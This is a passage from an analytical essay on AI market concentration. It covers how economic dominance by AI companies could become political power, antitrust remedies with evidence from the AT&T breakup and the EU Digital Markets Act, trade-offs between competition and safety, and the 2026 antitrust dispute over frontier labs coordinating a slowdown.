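Sytsma leaves open whether even a huge economic lead would bring political dominance, saying it would depend on institutions, deterrence and people's choices. To control a government, a very rich company or its leaders would also need some way to stop others from taxing, regulating or replacing them.

Dependence is one way this could happen. Suppose a government uses one company's AI to pay benefits, inspect tax returns and defend its networks, and would need two years to switch suppliers. A minister who wanted to break up the company would worry about those services failing before the next election. The company would not need to threaten anyone, because officials would already know the risk. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could use it to resist regulation or dictate terms.

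The government would also have power over the company, since it could pass laws, seize data centres or order the company to keep the service running. A public agency that kept a tested alternative would be in a much stronger position than one that had only the company's contractual promise of good service. Dependence becomes dangerous when the government cannot run the system itself and nobody else can take over quickly.

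Governments depend on workers, who can strike, and on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI automation could take away this leverage. Company directors and senior executives restrain a chief executive in a similar way, but they might lose much of their influence if AI systems could carry out the chief executive's wishes directly.

Taxes could shift power in the same direction. A government might get $60 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages, $5 from AI companies and $35 from other sources. If AI halved the wage revenue and the government made up the loss by taxing AI companies, those companies would provide $35. A company that paid half of the AI companies' share both before and after the change would go from providing 2.5 percent of the government's revenue to 17.5 percent. Ministers would have more reason to keep that company content, and less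 financial reason to care whether ordinary people had well-paid work.

People would still have their votes, and a country can rely on a narrow source of income without losing its democracy. Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains democratic, but it had strong institutions before it found the oil, and its oil industry still needed many workers to cooperate. Democracy would be harder to preserve if an AI company could also shape what voters read and believed.

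For economic dominance to become political entrenchment, most of these checks would have to fail:

| Check | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Rival AI suppliers | They close, or the government cannot switch to them in time |
| Courts and competition authorities | Cases take longer than the company needs to secure its position |
| Voters and legislators | They fear disruption too much to act, or the company controls much of the information they see |
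| Employees, directors and shareholders | AI replaces the staff who could refuse to cooperate, or the founders control the votes |
| Soldiers, police and civil servants | AI systems carry out orders that people would have refused |
| Foreign governments and suppliers | The leader no longer needs their chips, materials or trade, and can resist military pressure |

Some checks on dominance are already weak. The courts have still not settled the remedy in the Google search case, six years after the government sued, and a company organised by Anthropic's founders will hold just over half of the votes on most matters. Other checks are strong. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete closely, neither makes its own advanced chips, and both operate in countries whose governments could shut down their data centres.

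The checks also affect one another. Judges and legislators may hesitate to break up a government's only good supplier because doing so could endanger public services, and a company that survives one challenge gains time to become harder to replace. The loss of competing suppliers could therefore weaken several of the other checks long before AI took over the work of soldiers or civil servants.

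## Remedies for dominance and the evidence on them

Governments have several ways to keep a lead in AI from turning into lasting dominance, but each addresses a different cause. For example, a rule that makes it easy to move data between chatbots will not help a developer that cannot get chips.

| How dominance grows | Remedy | What it could mean in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders absorb their rivals | Merger control | Reviewing deals that hire a start-up's team and license its models |
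| Customers find it hard to leave | Interoperability and data portability | Letting people move an assistant's memory and connections to a rival |
| A supplier shuts rivals out | Non-discrimination rules or separation | Making a cloud company treat all developers alike, or sell its own model business |
| User data strengthen the leader | Data sharing | Giving rivals some of the leader's data |
| Entry costs too much | Public compute and open-weight models | Lending chips to new developers, or paying for models that anyone can download |
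| One firm is bound to supply the market | Utility-style regulation | Capping its prices and making it serve everyone |

Korinek and Vipra suggest giving authorities stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's secrets before a court undoes the deal. They also mention common API standards and services that offer several chatbots for one flat fee as ways to make switching easier. A common API would help a business that only sends requests to a model more than it would help someone whose personal agent has learned their habits and has access to their accounts.

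One proposed remedy for foreclosure draws on US utility law, which requires utilities to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. A cloud company could obey such a rule and still put a rival AI developer last in the queue for scarce chips. Separating ownership of the cloud and model businesses would remove the motive for this, but customers would lose any savings that come from having one owner.

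Data sharing conflicts with privacy law, so Korinek and Vipra suggest instead forbidding a company from using data from one of its businesses in another. If user data now matter as little as Goldstein and Salib think, neither measure would do much. To counter the feedback loop in AI research, Korinek and Vipra would make developers disclose research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools.

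A $1 billion public compute fund might help newcomers train models behind the frontier without helping any of them reach it. The fund could pay for many training runs as cheap as DeepSeek-V3's, but it equals less than 0.4 percent of the $276 billion that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies.

Utility regulators usually let a monopoly charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return. This is hard when costs change quickly. If the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a price cap that matched costs in January would be 13 times the cost by the next January.

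### What happened when the government took on AT&T

The telephone company AT&T, also known as the Bell System, provides some of the best evidence on remedies because the US government tried two very different ones on it.

In 1949, the US government sued AT&T for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, which bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. A 1956 settlement left AT&T intact but made it license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer studied the effect on 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. They compared how often other companies' later patents cited these patents and similar ones outside the settlement. Citations to the AT&T patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the others, mostly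 because of young and small companies.

In telecommunications itself, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Equipment makers could now use Bell's inventions for free but still had few customers, because the local telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric. The researchers conclude that free licences work only if the dominant firm cannot keep competitors out of the market for the product.

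That finding probably carries over to AI. If a government made Google publish its training methods, a newcomer would still need chips and a way onto people's phones. The 17 percent figure is harder to apply. Patents are already public, whereas much of what AI developers know is secret, so disclosure might help rivals more than Bell's licences did. It might also discourage research more. Bell's free licences covered only existing inventions, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on later ones, whereas a permanent duty to share AI research would reduce the reward for future work.

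The patent licences had left AT&T in control of its local telephone companies. The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T gave up those companies, which became seven regional firms with no reason to favour its equipment or long-distance service. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that the breakup raised US inventors' patenting in telecommunications by 19 percent, thanks to companies outside the Bell System. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes found that equipment makers became more productive, mainly because production shifted to more productive factories.

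Other things changed in those years, including cheaper computing and stronger patent protection, so the 19 percent estimate depends on how well the comparison with other technologies removes their influence. Patents also measure inventions rather than benefits to customers. By the end of 2006, mergers had partly reversed the break-up by combining four of the seven regional firms and the old AT&T into a single company.

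The closest equivalent in AI would be to separate a cloud business from a developer that competes with the cloud's customers. Splitting a developer in two would be different, because each regional telephone company kept its own wires and customers, while two halves of OpenAI would each have to pay to train the next model.

### Early results from the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. For example, they may not favour their own products in search results. The first gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024.

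Before then, someone who looked up an address on Google could click on the map to open Google Maps. Google removed that link in Europe to comply. Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi compared search trends in European countries with trends elsewhere and found that searches for "Google Maps" rose after the change, while searches for competing map services did not. The change seems to have added a step for users without bringing rivals any customers.

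Browsers did a little better. Apple and Google now have to show European phone users a list of browsers, and Mozilla, which benefits from such rules, reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France. But Firefox started from a low base. A browser that doubles its share from 1 to 2 percent of users has taken at most one percentage point from the leader.

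A US experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues helps explain these weak effects. When they made people who used Google on a computer choose a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points. But about a third of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Many had apparently underestimated a product they had never really used. The researchers also estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people clicked on from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. This small gain is a reason to expect little from the data sharing that a US court ordered in the Google search case, at least for ordinary search.

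People already try several chatbots, so asking them to choose one from a list on a new phone would probably change little. For personal agents, giving rivals equal access to the phone's calendar and messages might matter much more, because people cannot see how useful a rival agent is if it lacks that access.

The DMA may also be slow to reach AI developers. Korinek and Vipra point out that a company must meet the DMA's size criteria for three years, though the European Commission can act sooner after an investigation. They add that strict rules could drive companies away, noting that Google and Anthropic released early models later in Europe than elsewhere.

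### The case for leaving the market alone

Goldstein and Salib argue that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now. They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In Goldstein and Salib's reading, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they cannot profit from success. Patents follow the same logic by giving inventors a temporary monopoly.

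Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model that earns $250 million a month above its running costs until competitors match it. With a six-month lead, the developer earns $1.5 billion and makes a $500 million profit. If a sharing rule cut the lead to three months, the developer would earn $750 million and lose $250 million. It might train a cheaper model instead.

Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be close to ideal, with about four firms at the frontier and followers that soon take away their extra profits. They object most strongly to utility-style regulation, because a regulator would have to decide which improvements to pay for, and even leading researchers disagree about what will work. They prefer to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

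Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical of public AI developers. Investors are already putting large sums into the industry, and Meta has reportedly offered engineers pay packages of $100 million. A government project would have to match such offers or accept being behind the frontier, and it might mostly replace private investment. They would support a public developer that pursued a goal the market was likely to neglect.

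Regulation can also outlast its purpose. American railroads lost much of their power once trucks could compete with them. But Congress extended federal regulation to trucking in 1935 and did not lift most of it until 1980.

The innovation argument defends profits earned by being ahead, but a company can also earn high profits by buying its challengers or paying to be the default. Preventing those practices takes away much less of the reward for building a better model. Goldstein and Salib say little against measures that increase competition, and they deliberately leave chips, cloud computing and vertical integration out of their analysis. Their case is therefore strong against price controls on models, but it hardly applies to a rule that stops a cloud company from withholding compute from a rival.

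Those who want early action reply that a firm that is already dominant will be better able to fight regulation. The AT&T cases give this view some support, since 35 years passed between the first lawsuit and the break-up, and the patent settlement in between left AT&T's control of the equipment market largely intact. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so by the end of even a five-year case, the original complaint might no longer describe the market. Late action is therefore risky, but an early rule could become outdated just as fast.

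Mistakes are harder to undo with some remedies than with others. A government can stop enforcing a portability rule that proves unnecessary, but it cannot easily recreate an independent developer after a merger or restore investment that a badly chosen price cap has driven away. This favours reviewing mergers strictly and making switching easy early on, and holding back utility-style regulation until trailing developers have clearly stopped catching up.

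### When competition and safety conflict

Korinek and Vipra warn that making the AI market more competitive could conflict with making AI safe. Rivals may neglect safety to get ahead. Open-weight models help competition, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after people have downloaded it. If the risks become severe enough, they write, governments may have to accept less competition.

If each developer independently had a 1 percent chance per year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, the yearly chance that at least one would do so is 3.9 percent with four developers and 18.2 percent with 20. Haste increases the risk. If racing doubled each developer's chance to 2 percent, the total for four developers would be 7.8 percent.

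A single developer looks safest on these figures, at 1 percent, but the calculation leaves out what its owners might do with the only advanced AI in the world. Customers and governments would have no other supplier, and there would be no competitor with a reason to expose the developer's mistakes.

In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought considered an extreme version of this choice, asking whether Western countries should combine their work on AGI in one project. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China into moving faster. It could put all its effort into guarding one set of secrets, but would also attract more determined spies. They found the overall effects on racing and security hard to predict. They were more confident that one project would concentrate power, because rival developers and outside customers would no longer hold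 it in check, and they tentatively opposed it mainly for that reason.

Their conclusion depends on a judgement about which danger is greater, and someone who expected racing to cause a catastrophe within two years could reasonably conclude the opposite. It also compares one project with several. Going from four frontier developers to 20 might add a good deal of risk and only a little more protection against abuse of power.

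Safety rules for every developer could reduce haste without reducing the number of firms, but they can also protect the leading firms. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting restrictions that would hurt open models. It compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could enter the market. A fair test of such a rule is whether it applies to models based on what they can do, regardless of who built them, and whether a small developer could afford to comply.

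### The dispute over slowing down together

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He proposed that each frontier company give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to doing the first. The agreement among companies needed the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

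*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) explains why a joint pause could violate US antitrust law. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause could look like one of these. Even if a court did weigh the benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

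The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A developer that stops on its own under public pressure is fairly safe because it makes no agreement. Separate contracts that let the same auditor order each developer to pause are easier to defend than a direct pact between developers, but still resemble one. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

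Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported his proposals on September 12, the day they appeared. Altman said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

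Publicly supporting an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the essay says the next step needs government approval. The companies also kept competing. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. They might have moved faster without an agreement, but the subscribers would have to show that one existed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had stayed out of the effort, and Constantin (2026) observes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg's reasons, liability and competition, match the argument in the lawsuit.

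Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argued that companies can already share safety information without colluding. She feared an exemption would create a cartel and weaken the threat of lawsuits, which has made cars and medicines safer.

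Antitrust specialists were less supportive of a waiver than Amodei, but more open to some official help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected their answers in November. Most opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation, but that guidance would be useful, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety, since they have no expertise in doing so. The Chamber published a selection of anonymous answers, so they are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view was.

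A slowdown could also let followers catch up with the leaders. If the leaders halved their pace while followers four months behind kept theirs, the followers would draw level in eight months, unless they slowed too because they had nothing new to copy. The leaders therefore have a commercial reason to want limits that bind everyone, and Amodei himself presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For customers, the worst result would be an agreement that slowed the followers as well and left the leaders free to raise prices. A narrow permission to coordinate could guard against this by covering test results and safety thresholds but not prices, customers or release dates for products that pass the tests.

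Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. President Trump had rejected calls for regulation in September, though on September 29 he published a voluntary AI safety accord signed by six companies, including Meta (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also moved towards legislation, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He conceded that a company in the lead can pull others more strongly towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field.
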